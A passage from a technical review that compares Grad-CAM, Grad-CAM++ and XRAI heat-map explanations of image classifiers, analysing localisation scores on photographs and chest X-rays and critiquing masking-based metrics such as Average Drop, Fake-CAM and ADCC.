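Another way to avoid a threshold is to measure what share of a map's total heat falls inside the box. *Score-CAM* (2019), which introduced a rival method, calls this the energy-based pointing game. This measure tends to favour the opposite kind of map from the VOC test. In the dog example, taking square roots lowers the share from 88% to 69%, because it brightens the background along with the body.

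Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ get similar results. With VGG-16 and 500 ImageNet photographs, *Score-CAM* reports 49.3% for Grad-CAM++ and 48.1% for Grad-CAM. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) reports 49.14% and 47.76%, respectively, on 1,000 photographs. *IS-CAM* (2020) tests three networks on 2,000 photographs and finds differences of less than 0.2 points. Grad-CAM++ is ahead in VGG-16 and behind in ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet.

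All three papers propose methods of their own, so there is no obvious reason to expect a bias towards either Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM++. Their set-ups differ enough that only comparisons within one paper mean much. For example, the method introduced in *Score-CAM* gets 63.7% in that paper, 51.14% in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* and 43.07% in *IS-CAM* with VGG-16.

The original pointing game, a simpler version, checks whether the hottest point falls inside a box. *Abs-CAM* (2022) reports 57.6% for Grad-CAM++ and 58.9% for Grad-CAM on 300 images, a difference of about four images. This score doesn't depend on how far the heat spreads, so covering a whole object doesn't raise it.

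If Grad-CAM++ adds heat and the share inside the box stays the same, about that same share of the added heat must fall inside the box. The near ties are therefore consistent with maps that are broader but no more concentrated on the object. Grad-CAM++ may still cover objects more completely, as the bird results suggest, because some of the added heat can cover more of the object while some falls on the background.

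### Images with several objects

Chattopadhyay and colleagues support their claim that Grad-CAM++ shows several objects of one class with the toy example of three patches and with selected photographs, including two where Grad-CAM++ marks all the dogs and Grad-CAM does not. They show similar pictures for AlexNet and ResNet-50, but they don't break down any score by the number of objects, which would test the claim more directly.

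Most of the scores above can't detect the improvement, even in principle. For example, an image might contain two dogs of equal size, far apart, with one map covering exactly one dog and another covering exactly both.

| Score | Map covering one dog | Map covering both dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap on VOC, with pooled boxes | 0.5 | 1 |
| Recall of outlined pixels | 50% | 100% |
| Hottest point in a box | Hit | Hit |
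| Share of heat inside the boxes | 100% | 100% |
| Box accuracy at 50% overlap | Correct | Correct |

The pointing game counts a hit on any one of the annotated objects, and Selvaraju and colleagues noted that it therefore measures only precision. Box accuracy also requires a match with only one object, and it can penalise the better map. If a map highlights two dogs standing close together and their heat merges, the program draws one box around both. If there is any gap between them, that box overlaps each dog's own box by less than half, so the image counts as an error.

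The energy-based tests often exclude images with several objects of the class. *Score-CAM* uses only images with a single box for the class, "for convenience", and *Shap-CAM* (2022) and *SUNY* (2023) apply the same filter. These results therefore can't support or refute the claim about several objects.

Overlap on VOC and recall on OpenImages would both be higher for a method that finds the second dog. But the published scores average over all the images, so they don't show how much of a difference comes from pictures with several objects. The VOC scores also depend on the fixed threshold, and on OpenImages, where the threshold doesn't matter, Grad-CAM++ leads by only 0.3 points.

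Example pictures in other papers give mixed evidence. *Score-CAM* includes an example in which Grad-CAM tends to mark one object and Grad-CAM++ marks them all. *Multi-scale discriminative Region Discovery for Weakly-Supervised Object Localization* (2019) shows photographs of animals, boats and bicycles in which Grad-CAM++ finds only some of the objects, while the paper's own method finds every one. Researchers choose pictures that suit their argument, so these examples don't show how often Grad-CAM++ succeeds, only that it sometimes finds every object and sometimes misses some. Such mixed results are expected from a method that can rebalance channels but not positions within a channel.

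A heat map can also mark every object without separating one from another. *Unveiling the Potential of Structure Preserving for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) counts errors involving several objects as a separate category and finds that they are the largest source of error for its method. It attributes this to training on class labels, which indicate that a picture contains a dog but not how many dogs there are. Grad-CAM++ has the same limitation. It may highlight a second dog, but its map doesn't show the boundary between the two.

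A proper test would group images by the number of objects, choose the best threshold for each method, and report what fraction of the objects each map covers. It should also vary whether the objects look alike, because the Grad-CAM++ formula can help only when the objects excite different channels. For a photograph of two dogs, the test should check whether the network used the second dog, for example by hiding that dog and seeing whether the class score falls. If the first dog was enough for the network's answer, a map that highlights both would cover more of the objects but could misrepresent the basis for the decision.

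### Which map people preferred

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also asked 13 people with no background in deep learning to compare the two methods. The comparison covered 250 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of the five classes that VGG-16 recognised best. For each photograph, participants saw both methods' explanation maps without knowing which was which, and could choose one or answer "same".

Each photograph was worth one point, divided according to the votes. If five people chose Grad-CAM++, four chose Grad-CAM and four said "same", Grad-CAM++ got 0.38 points and the other two options got 0.31 each. The totals were 109.69 for Grad-CAM++, 56.08 for Grad-CAM and 84.23 for "same". Grad-CAM++ got about 44% of all votes, and 66% of the votes that expressed a preference.

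Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM++ inspires more trust in the model. But they told the participants the class and asked which map best described the object in the image, which is a question about localisation. The participants could see the object but couldn't know which parts of the image the network had used, so their answers can't measure faithfulness.

The format probably also helped Grad-CAM++. An explanation map darkens the parts of the photograph with little heat, so a broader heat map leaves more of the object visible. People who want the map to show the object will reasonably prefer the broader one, even if the network based its decision only on an animal's head.

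### XRAI on outlined objects

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested XRAI on ImageNet photographs in which people had outlined the objects, and reported three scores. By the usual definitions, AUC is the chance that a random object pixel is hotter than a random background pixel, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and mean absolute error is the average absolute difference between the map and a mask that is one on the object and zero elsewhere.

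| Method | AUC | F1 | Mean absolute error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.710 | 0.674 | 0.219 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white baselines | 0.729 | 0.681 | 0.216 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.742 | 0.715 | 0.194 |
| XRAI | 0.836 | 0.786 | 0.149 |

XRAI's lead over Grad-CAM is much larger than Grad-CAM++'s lead in most of the tests above. The threshold problem doesn't explain XRAI's lead, because AUC depends only on how a map ranks the pixels. In the dog example, taking the square root of each value in the map would leave the AUC unchanged.

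XRAI's lead in the table comes from adding up attributions over segments. XRAI starts from integrated gradients with black and white baselines, which on their own do slightly worse than Grad-CAM on all three scores. Adding up these attributions over segments raises AUC by 0.107 and F1 by 0.105.

Kapishnikov and colleagues, like Chattopadhyay and colleagues, offer example pictures as evidence that their method handles several objects. In a photograph of two goldfinches, XRAI selects one bird when limited to 3% of the image and both birds at 10%. In another, it picks out two Norfolk terriers. In their examples, Grad-CAM tends to put its heat between the objects and to miss part of each when the selected area is small. The case for XRAI is stronger here than the case for Grad-CAM++, because XRAI can rank two separate segments high without heating the space between them. But these pictures are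 also selected examples, and the segmentation scores are not broken down by the number of objects in an image.

### How much the segments contribute

XRAI's segments follow edges in the photograph, regardless of the classifier. People outlining a dog also follow visible edges, whereas radiologists may have to outline a shadow with no clear border. XRAI may therefore match people's outlines of the dog well because both follow the same edges, even if its attributions contain little information about the dog's shape.

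Averaging alone can turn a weak signal into a sharp outline. Suppose the attributions are mostly noise, but object pixels are on average half a standard deviation hotter than background pixels. A random object pixel then beats a random background pixel 64% of the time, for an AUC of 0.64. Averaging over segments of 25 pixels makes the noise five times smaller. If each segment lies wholly on the object or wholly on the background, and the noise in neighbouring pixels is independent, AUC rises to 0.96. The classifier supplied only the weak signal, while the segments supplied the clean outline. (Real attributions have correlated noise, so the gain would be smaller.)

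Kapishnikov and colleagues answer this concern in part by pointing out that nothing in the algorithm makes it choose segments that match how people see an image, and that XRAI builds the goldfinch from many segments instead of finding one ready-made. This is a fair point about the order of the segments, which is set by the attributions and so depends on the classifier ranking a bird above a branch. But the classifier doesn't determine the boundary between them, and a score based on outlines rewards both the ranking and the boundary.

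Several controls could separate these contributions:

- **Grad-CAM's heat over the same segments.** If it also reached an AUC of about 0.84, XRAI's lead would come from the segments and not from better attributions. If it stayed near 0.74, integrated gradients would be contributing something that Grad-CAM lacks.
- **Random attributions over the same segments.** This would show how well the segments do with no information from the classifier.
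- **XRAI's own attributions over square tiles.** Tiles of similar size would average out noise without following edges, so the difference from XRAI would show what the edges add.

XRAI might locate objects better than chance even with random attributions, which contain no information from the classifier. It covers the image about six times with overlapping segments and ranks each pixel by the first of its segments to be selected, usually the one with the highest average attribution. Averages of random numbers vary more in small segments than in large ones, so a pixel's highest average tends to be higher where the segments are small. If a detailed object breaks into small segments while the sky behind it forms one large segment, XRAI would tend to select the object first.

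Kapishnikov and colleagues tested random maps and edge maps only in a separate experiment with blurred images. They did not pool these maps over segments or include them in their localisation table.

*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* smoothed integrated gradients with a blur instead of summing them over segments, and found that heavy blurring improved localisation. Some of the gain from segments may therefore come from smoothing alone. Even with smoothing, integrated gradients averaged 57.5 on OpenImages, compared with 60.5 for class activation maps (CAM) on the same classifiers.

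The other result comes from a method that is close to adding the photograph's edges to a Grad-CAM map. *F-CAM* adds a small network that redraws a heat map at full resolution, and trains it, among other things, to give similar heat to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The researchers froze the classifier during this training, so what it used to classify the image could not change.

| Method | Birds | Birds, redrawn | OpenImages | OpenImages, redrawn |
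|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 68.2 | 87.4 | 61.2 | 69.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 76.4 | 89.0 | 61.5 | 66.0 |

Redrawing the maps raised Grad-CAM's score by 19.2 points on birds and 8.6 on OpenImages. It also cut Grad-CAM++'s lead on birds to 1.6 points and put Grad-CAM ahead on OpenImages. The added network can learn from thousands of photographs what birds generally look like, which pooling over segments cannot do. Still, given the size of the gain, Grad-CAM would probably close much of its gap to XRAI if it used the same segments.

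## Localisation on medical images

Disease on an X-ray often has no clear border, so localisation with heat maps is harder on medical images than on photographs. Researchers can also train a second network directly on clinicians' outlines and measure how much better it locates the disease than the heat maps do.

### XRAI and Grad-CAM on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared eight heat map methods, including XRAI and Grad-CAM but not Grad-CAM++. (The figures here come from their preprint. The journal version followed in 2021 as *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*.)

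The researchers used two collections of chest X-rays. One has outlines of pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), and 246 of its 1,068 test images are positive. The other has boxes around signs of pneumonia, and 601 of its 1,486 test images are positive. They fine-tuned two standard networks, InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121, on each collection. The networks classified the test images well, with AUCs from 0.889 to 0.936.

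Their main localisation score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Like the score used for OpenImages, it needs no threshold. They prefer it to the pixel AUC because the findings are small. Suppose a finding covers 100 of 10,000 pixels, and a heat map's hottest 1,000 pixels include all 100, mixed at random with 900 healthy ones. The AUC is high, at 0.95, but only one in ten of the hot pixels belongs to the finding, and the AUPRC is about 0.10.

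Arun and colleagues compared the heat maps with two benchmarks. The lower benchmark is the average of all the outlines or boxes in the training and validation images, used as the same mask for every X-ray. The upper benchmark is a network they trained on the outlines or boxes, a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia.

| Map | Pneumothorax: AUPRC | Pneumothorax: AUC | Pneumonia: AUPRC | Pneumonia: AUC |
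|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | – | 0.669 | – | 0.787 |
| Grad-CAM | – | 0.651 | – | 0.809 |
| Fixed average mask | 0.142 | 0.730 | 0.465 | 0.886 |
| XRAI | 0.224 | 0.800 | 0.519 | 0.890 |
| Trained localiser | 0.404 | 0.874 | 0.596 | 0.947 |

XRAI was the only one of the eight methods to score significantly higher by AUPRC than a fixed mask showing where the disease usually appears. Grad-CAM was statistically level with the mask on pneumothorax and below it on pneumonia, so the mask located pneumonia better than Grad-CAM's map of the patient's own X-ray.

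XRAI's lead is modest too. On pneumonia, its AUC is only 0.004 above the mask's. On pneumothorax, its AUPRC varied by ±0.240 around a mean of 0.224. Since the score can't be negative, XRAI must have done very badly on many images and well on some others. The trained localisers beat every heat map on both collections. They had the advantage of training on outlines that the classifiers weren't given, but Arun and colleagues reasonably conclude that anyone who wants to locate a finding should train a network to do it.

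Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms*, repeated these tests on X-rays of the arm and hand. Three specialist radiologists drew boxes on 638 abnormal test images, and a majority vote decided each pixel's label. XRAI had the highest AUC of six methods, 0.863, and Grad-CAM had the lowest, 0.755. The abnormalities included metal implants, whose sharp, bright edges should suit XRAI's segments. Their short conference abstract gives no uncertainty for the scores and no fixed mask for comparison. Still, XRAI's lead over Grad-CAM is similar on all four sets of images: 0.108 on limbs, 0.149 on pneumothorax, 0.081 on pneumonia, and 0.094 on the photographs that Kapishnikov and colleagues used.

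### Small and diffuse findings

Both networks in the chest X-ray study end in a 10×10 grid, so each cell covers 1% of the image. A pneumothorax may appear as a thin rim of air beside the lung. Suppose the rim spans 2% of the image's width and 40% of its height, or 0.8% of its area. It passes through at least four cells. Even if Grad-CAM highlighted only those four, the overlap (intersection over union) would be 0.8/4 = 0.2, and interpolation would blur the heat further. A pneumonia box three cells wide and four cells high is much easier to match. In the worst alignment it touches 20 cells, and highlighting all of them still gives an overlap of 12/20 = 0.6.

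Arun and colleagues explain their results similarly. Grad-CAM came second of the eight methods on pneumonia, where its smooth heat could fill a box. When the target is a detailed outline instead, heat that spills over the edge lowers the score. Boxes are also easier targets because they include healthy pixels around the finding.

Grad-CAM++ uses the same grid, so its alphas may make a small finding brighter, but they can't make it sharper.

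XRAI has no coarse grid, but its segments depend on visible edges, and a grey image has fewer of them. Colour can separate a red berry from an equally bright green leaf in a photograph, but each pixel in an X-ray has only a brightness, so equally bright neighbours merge whatever they are. A chest X-ray also projects the whole chest onto one plane, and its strongest edges often belong to ribs or the heart. The segmentation may therefore cut a patch of pneumonia in two along a rib and join each half to healthy lung.

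Diffuse findings are even harder to localise, because a faint shadow can end up in one large segment with healthy tissue. XRAI spreads the shadow's attribution evenly over the whole segment, so if the shadow makes up 5% of it, 95% of the highlighted pixels are healthy. Radiologists also disagree about where such a shadow ends, so even a perfect map would not match every radiologist's outline.

Given all this, and Google's advice against using XRAI on X-rays, XRAI's results are better than expected. Its AUC was higher than that of integrated gradients by 0.131 on pneumothorax and 0.103 on pneumonia, close to the 0.107 that segments added on photographs. This is possibly because the segments don't need to follow the disease. If they separate the lungs from the shoulders and the black background, and XRAI ranks the lungs first, the AUC is already high. The fixed mask supports this explanation,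 because it gets an AUC of 0.886 on pneumonia from typical anatomy alone.

Arun and colleagues also drew XRAI maps for networks with random weights, and these located both diseases significantly worse than the maps for the trained networks. This suggests that XRAI's localisation comes partly from the trained classifier and not only from the segments, but it doesn't show how much the classifier contributes. The comparison is close to the control with random attributions that Kapishnikov and colleagues left out of their test on photographs.

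### Retraining the classifier

If a hospital retrains a classifier on the same data, the new version may be just as accurate and still give different heat maps. To test this, Arun and colleagues measured repeatability by comparing the maps of two separately trained InceptionV3 networks, and reproducibility by comparing the maps of an InceptionV3 and a DenseNet-121.

Arun and colleagues measured agreement between maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which combines local brightness, contrast and structure. Identical maps score 1 and maps with no structural similarity score 0. They set the pass mark at 0.5. XRAI had the highest repeatability and reproducibility of the eight methods on both collections. Its repeatability for pneumonia was even higher than the RetinaNet's. Grad-CAM passed both tests on pneumonia but failed both on pneumothorax.

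The pass mark is too lenient for XRAI. For another purpose, Arun and colleagues also measured the average similarity between maps for different X-rays, using 50 random pairs of maps from one trained network.

| Maps compared | Pneumothorax: SSIM | Pneumonia: SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI, same architecture trained twice (repeatability) | 0.643 ± 0.092 | 0.836 ± 0.055 |
| XRAI, two architectures (reproducibility) | 0.487 ± 0.084 | 0.754 ± 0.062 |
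| XRAI, one network, different X-rays | 0.631 | 0.646 |
| Trained localiser, trained twice | 0.976 ± 0.024 | 0.802 ± 0.048 |

On pneumothorax, two trainings of the same architecture gave XRAI maps that were hardly more alike than one network's maps of two unrelated patients. Maps from two different architectures were even less alike. XRAI's "pass" for repeatability on pneumothorax therefore means very little. On pneumonia, the maps agree much more than maps of unrelated X-rays do, so the agreement is probably real.

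XRAI also has a built-in advantage in these tests because its segments depend only on the image. Both networks' maps therefore consist of the same segments and can differ only in the ranking of those segments. Arun and colleagues suggest that combining small regions into larger ones stabilises the maps. This helps users who want stable maps, but a method can also be stable because it responds weakly to the model. XRAI's maps did change too little when Arun and colleagues randomised the network's weights.

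The choice of measure also matters. An earlier paper by the same group, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), compared maps on the pneumonia data using rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels instead of local patterns. By that measure, Grad-CAM's maps agreed most across architectures. On the limb X-rays, Venkatesh and colleagues found that XRAI and Grad-CAM both passed the tests for repeatability and reproducibility.

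Agreement between maps is distinct from faithfulness. Two networks can reach the same accuracy with different clues, and faithful maps of those networks should differ. Networks could easily use different clues on the X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, where most parts of the image were enough to identify a hospital. Arun and colleagues accept that the explanations need not agree, and treat robustness only as a desirable property.

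### Newer results

The above comparisons of XRAI with Grad-CAM are several years old and use the same two architectures. Newer studies that check heat maps against specialists' judgement have produced sharply conflicting results for plain Grad-CAM.

In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist with five years of experience rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a 3D network, 50 from each of three datasets, without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 marked a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. The paper proposes a rival to that network, so there was little reason to tune Grad-CAM, but poor tuning alone seems unlikely to explain why every map missed the core.

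*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports the opposite. On 912 CT images, Grad-CAM maps had a mean overlap of 0.72 ± 0.08 with lesions that radiologists had outlined, which is surprisingly high for a coarse map. If the lesion and the hot region were concentric circles, with the lesion inside, this overlap would mean that the hot region was only 18% wider than the lesion. Such a close match would be easier to achieve with large lesions, closely cropped images or a finer layer.

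The other figures in that paper also call for caution. The hottest point fell on the lesion in 91% of cases, so it missed in roughly 80 images if all 912 contained a lesion. Yet the paper reports only three to five cases in which Grad-CAM missed a lesion or marked it too weakly, mostly nodules that were under 3 mm or had low contrast, which should be the hardest kinds. The radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw the maps, but they had already read the same scans without them, so the second reading could explain some of the gain.

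These two results can't be combined into an overall judgement of Grad-CAM, because the scans, networks and scores all differ. They show that Grad-CAM's localisation depends heavily on the set-up, so comparing several methods on one classifier is more useful than any single score.

Many medical papers that use Grad-CAM++ only show example maps. *A Deep Learning Framework with Qualitative Post Hoc Explanation* shows Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps of eye images and states that they are for visual inspection, with no comparison against experts' outlines. *Explainable ensemble deep learning with semantic searching for skin disease classification* also relies on visual inspection, because its dataset of skin images has no lesion outlines. Its Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps marked the melanomas clearly but were less clear on some other conditions. The paper also takes the network's high confidence as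 a sign that it relied on the lesion, but a network that had learned to recognise a ruler beside the lesion could be just as confident.

*Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of tuberculosis screening, also shows XRAI and Grad-CAM side by side on ten chest X-rays. The two methods mostly marked similar regions, but sometimes differed in the extent and strength of the heat. This fits the scores above, since a method can gain a lot of overlap by drawing a better boundary around roughly the same place.

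### What poor overlap can mean

A heat map that misses the disease may still be faithful, because the model may have used something else, such as the side markers on COVID-19 X-rays. Arun and colleagues give another example. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube to drain the air, so a tube on the X-ray is good evidence of a pneumothorax. Much of the tube can lie outside the area outlined as the pneumothorax, so a faithful map of a classifier that relies on tubes would score badly. Other clues have no particular location. An X-ray that was taken with a portable machine or shows low lung volumes suggests that the patient is ill enough to be in hospital, which makes pneumonia more likely, but a box around the pneumonia wouldn't capture either clue.

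Good overlap is just as ambiguous, because the fixed mask locates pneumonia with an AUC of 0.886 even though it contains no information about any classifier. XRAI and Grad-CAM explain the same classifier in this study, so where their maps conflict about what it used, at least one must be wrong. XRAI's better overlap is evidence that Grad-CAM is wrong only if the classifier is known to have relied on the outlined disease.

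Overlap also can't be used to score maps for false alarms, because these images contain no disease to outline. Yet these are the cases where a doctor most needs to know what caused the model's error. In the tuberculosis study, the model had wrongly classified five of the ten X-rays as abnormal.

A heat map can even stay on the right spot while the model's performance drops. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays so subtly that experts had trouble telling which ones had changed. The AUC of a commercial prototype fell by 8.6%, but its heat maps stayed the same, so their overlap with a radiologist's outline would not have changed either.

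## Scores from masking or blurring the image

If a heat map is faithful, showing the classifier only the parts that the map marks should keep the output high, and hiding those parts should lower it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues based three scores on this idea, and Kapishnikov and colleagues based two curves on it. In these original tests, Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM on most scores, while XRAI and Grad-CAM performed about equally.

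### Average Drop, Increase in Confidence and Win rate

Chattopadhyay and colleagues give the classifier each image's explanation map, in which the low-scoring parts are dark. For image $i$, let $Y_i$ be the classifier's confidence in the class when it sees the full image, and $O_i$ its confidence when it sees only the explanation map. Average Drop is then

$$\text{Average Drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\;Y_i-O_i)}{Y_i}.$$

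Increase in Confidence is the percentage of images for which $O_i$ is higher than $Y_i$. The Win rate is the percentage of images on which one method's explanation map reduces confidence less than the other method's map does.

The table works through four invented images.

| Image | Confidence, full image | Confidence, Grad-CAM | Drop | Confidence, Grad-CAM++ | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 50% | 0.60 | 25% |
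| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0% | 0.45 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 80% | 0.36 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 25% | 0.57 | 5% |

Grad-CAM++ does better than Grad-CAM on Average Drop, with 25 against 38.75, and has a Win rate of 75%. But Grad-CAM has the higher Increase in Confidence, 25% against 0%, because of the second image. Confidence can rise when the heat map darkens something distracting, such as an object of another class.

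### Results by network

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested three image classifiers on ImageNet and PASCAL VOC 2007. They also applied both methods to 3,000 sports videos, using C3D, a network that classifies short clips.

| Data | Network | Average Drop: Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Increase in Confidence: Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Win rate of Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 36.84 | 46.56 | 17.05 | 13.42 | 70.72 |
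| ImageNet | AlexNet | 62.75 | 82.86 | 8.24 | 3.16 | 86.56 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 28.90 | 30.36 | 22.16 | 22.11 | 60.51 |
| VOC 2007 | VGG-16 | 19.53 | 28.54 | 18.96 | 21.43 | 61.47 |
| VOC 2007 | AlexNet | 29.16 | 45.82 | 19.76 | 14.38 | 72.79 |
| VOC 2007 | ResNet-50 | 16.19 | 20.86 | 19.52 | 21.99 | 58.61 |
| Sports videos | C3D | 59.79 | 95.26 | 6.68 | 0.84 | 94.09 |

(For VGG-16 on VOC, the paper gives Grad-CAM a Win rate of 39.44%. The two rates add up to more than 100%, so at least one of them must be wrong.)

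Grad-CAM++ has the lower Average Drop in every row, but its lead depends heavily on the network. On ImageNet it leads by 20 points with AlexNet but by only 1.5 with ResNet-50, the most accurate of the three networks.

On VOC, however, Grad-CAM has the higher Increase in Confidence for two of the three networks. It leads by 2.47 points, or about 62 of the 2,510 images, with both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Chattopadhyay and colleagues nevertheless describe the VOC results as further support for Grad-CAM++. VOC photographs often contain objects of several classes, and Grad-CAM subtracts evidence for other classes, so it may be more likely to darken a competing object. This doesn't explain the AlexNet result, unless Grad-CAM's maps for that network are so dark that they also hide most of the right object.

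Chattopadhyay and colleagues also notice that more accurate networks have a lower Average Drop, and suggest that the score could help in training networks that generalise better. But accurate networks may just cope better with darkened pictures. These networks learned from ordinary photographs, so part of every drop probably occurs because the explanation map looks unusual, not because evidence is missing.

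### Brighter maps and Fake-CAM

A heat map can improve its Average Drop by keeping more of the image visible. The dog in the localisation example has 10 head pixels at a heat of 1 and 30 body pixels at 0.16. If we assume for simplicity that the network's confidence is proportional to the dog's total brightness, the explanation map keeps 14.8/40 of the confidence, a drop of 63%. Taking the square root of every heat value raises the body to 0.4 and reduces the drop to 45%, although the map still ranks the pixels in the same order.

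Adding irrelevant background usually doesn't worsen the score either, because it gives the network more of the original picture. Grad-CAM++ tends to produce broader maps than Grad-CAM, so some of its lead could come from this. In one of the videos, it highlights a whole football pitch, while Grad-CAM marks only parts of a player's body. Grad-CAM's Average Drop of 95.26 on the videos means that the network could recognise almost nothing from its explanation maps.

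Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, tested an extreme case of this weakness with Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except at the top left pixel, where it is 0. The map contains no information about the classifier. On the ImageNet validation set, with VGG-16, it had an Average Drop of 0.15, compared with 32.88 for Grad-CAM++ and 26.13 for Score-CAM, the best real method they tested. With ResNet-50, the Average Drop was 0.38 for Fake-CAM, 12.82 for Grad-CAM++ and 8.61 for Score-CAM.

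Fake-CAM also had an Increase in Confidence of 45.51 with VGG-16, more than twice the 20.10 of Grad-CAM++. Changing one corner pixel barely affects the confidence, but it raises it nearly as often as it lowers it, and a rise of any size counts toward the score. Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM beats the real methods on both scores for every network. Their table supports this for Average Drop, but Score-CAM has the higher Increase in Confidence with ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101.

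### Comparing the methods at equal area

Grad-CAM++ might do well only because its maps highlight more of the image, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared the methods at equal quantiles. For each image, they blacked out the lowest-heat fraction $\theta$ of the pixels and showed the rest at full brightness. They plotted the model's remaining confidence, as a percentage of the original, against $\theta$. They report that Grad-CAM++ was at least as faithful as Grad-CAM at every quantile.

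This is a better test than Average Drop, because only the order of the pixels matters. In the dog example, the original map and its square root would get the same score, as they should. But the result appears only as a curve averaged over the dataset, without numbers or a measure of uncertainty, so it doesn't show how much of the lead in Average Drop remains under this test. Blacking out pixels also creates hard edges, which can themselves affect a network's output.

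The areas may not have been quite equal, either. Grad-CAM's final ReLU can set a large part of a map to exactly zero. If 40% of the pixels are zero, the threshold is zero for any $\theta$ up to 0.4. No pixel lies below it, so the formula blacks out nothing and the network receives the whole image. That would favour Grad-CAM, so it can't explain a lead for Grad-CAM++.

Poppi and colleagues report two other scores that depend only on the order of the pixels. Insertion adds pixels, hottest first, and measures the area under the curve of the class probability, so higher is better. Deletion removes pixels in the same order and measures the same area, so lower is better. Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM on both scores for all six networks. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ scored 53.51 on insertion against 48.48 for Grad-CAM, and 14.10 on deletion against 17.49.

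These results are the best support for the equal-area reply, although one of them looks odd. With VGG-16, Grad-CAM scored 19.56 on insertion and Fake-CAM scored 35.70. A working method should do better than Fake-CAM, because almost all of Fake-CAM's pixels are tied and their order is essentially arbitrary. Either Grad-CAM fails on VGG-16, perhaps because negative gradients outweigh positive ones in some channels, or something in the set-up put it at a disadvantage.

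### Three tests of the same network

Three studies report sharply different Average Drop results for ResNet-50 on the ImageNet validation set. Two also report the average heat of the maps as a percentage.

| Study | Average Drop: Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Average heat: Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 28.90 | 30.36 | – | – |
| Poppi and colleagues | 12.82 | 32.99 | 43.99 | 22.24 |
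| Cai | 14.27 | 13.84 | 41.16 | 38.42 |

Where Grad-CAM's maps have half as much heat as those of Grad-CAM++, its Average Drop is more than twice as high, but where the amounts of heat are about equal, so are the scores. One would expect this if Average Drop mainly depended on how much of the image stays visible.

It is unclear why Grad-CAM's maps were so much darker in one study. Cai used a modified class score and, for this table, the layer just before average pooling, while Poppi and colleagues used the last convolutional layer. The choice of layer alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because Grad-CAM's Average Drop was still only 16.91 when Cai tested the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50.

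Cai's other scores also favour Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM scored 1.4 to 5.5 points higher than Grad-CAM++ on Increase in Confidence in all eight convolutional networks. Cai also measured the drop in confidence after darkening the parts of the image with the most heat, where a larger drop is better. Grad-CAM had the larger drop in seven of the eight networks, usually by less than a point.

The last score also favours broad maps, because a map that is 1 everywhere would black out the whole image and cause a very large drop. Grad-CAM led despite this bias in six of the seven networks where it led, since its maps there had less heat than those of Grad-CAM++. The leads are small, but they count against the idea that Grad-CAM++ is generally more faithful.

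### ADCC, a score that penalises broad maps

Poppi and colleagues proposed a composite score, which they call Average DCC (ADCC), to stop maps like Fake-CAM from winning. It combines Average Drop with two other quantities:

- **Coherency** measures whether a method gives the same heat map again when it explains the explanation map instead of the full image. It is the correlation between the two heat maps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
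- **Complexity** is in effect the average heat of the map, so a map that is 1 everywhere has a complexity of 1.

ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, one minus complexity, and one minus Average Drop, with all three written as fractions:

$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{Average Drop}}\right)^{-1}.$$

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is low whenever any of its parts is low. Fake-CAM has almost perfect coherency and Average Drop, but one minus its complexity is nearly zero, so its ADCC is 0.01%.

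With ResNet-50, the three parts for Grad-CAM++ are 0.978, 0.560 and 0.872, giving an ADCC of 75.9%. For Grad-CAM they are 0.828, 0.778 and 0.670, giving 75.3%. The totals are almost equal because Grad-CAM++ keeps the network more confident but marks more of the image.

The table gives ADCC as a percentage for the networks that Poppi and colleagues tested, with Cai's results where available.

| Network | Poppi and colleagues: Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Cai: Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM |
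|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 75.65 | 53.52 | 79.01 | 78.14 |
| ResNet-18 | 74.24 | 69.98 | 75.34 | 77.10 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.86 | 75.27 | 77.20 | 78.64 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.34 | 76.40 | 77.65 | 78.98 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 73.16 | 76.09 | 74.79 | 76.39 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 74.61 | 77.62 | – | – |

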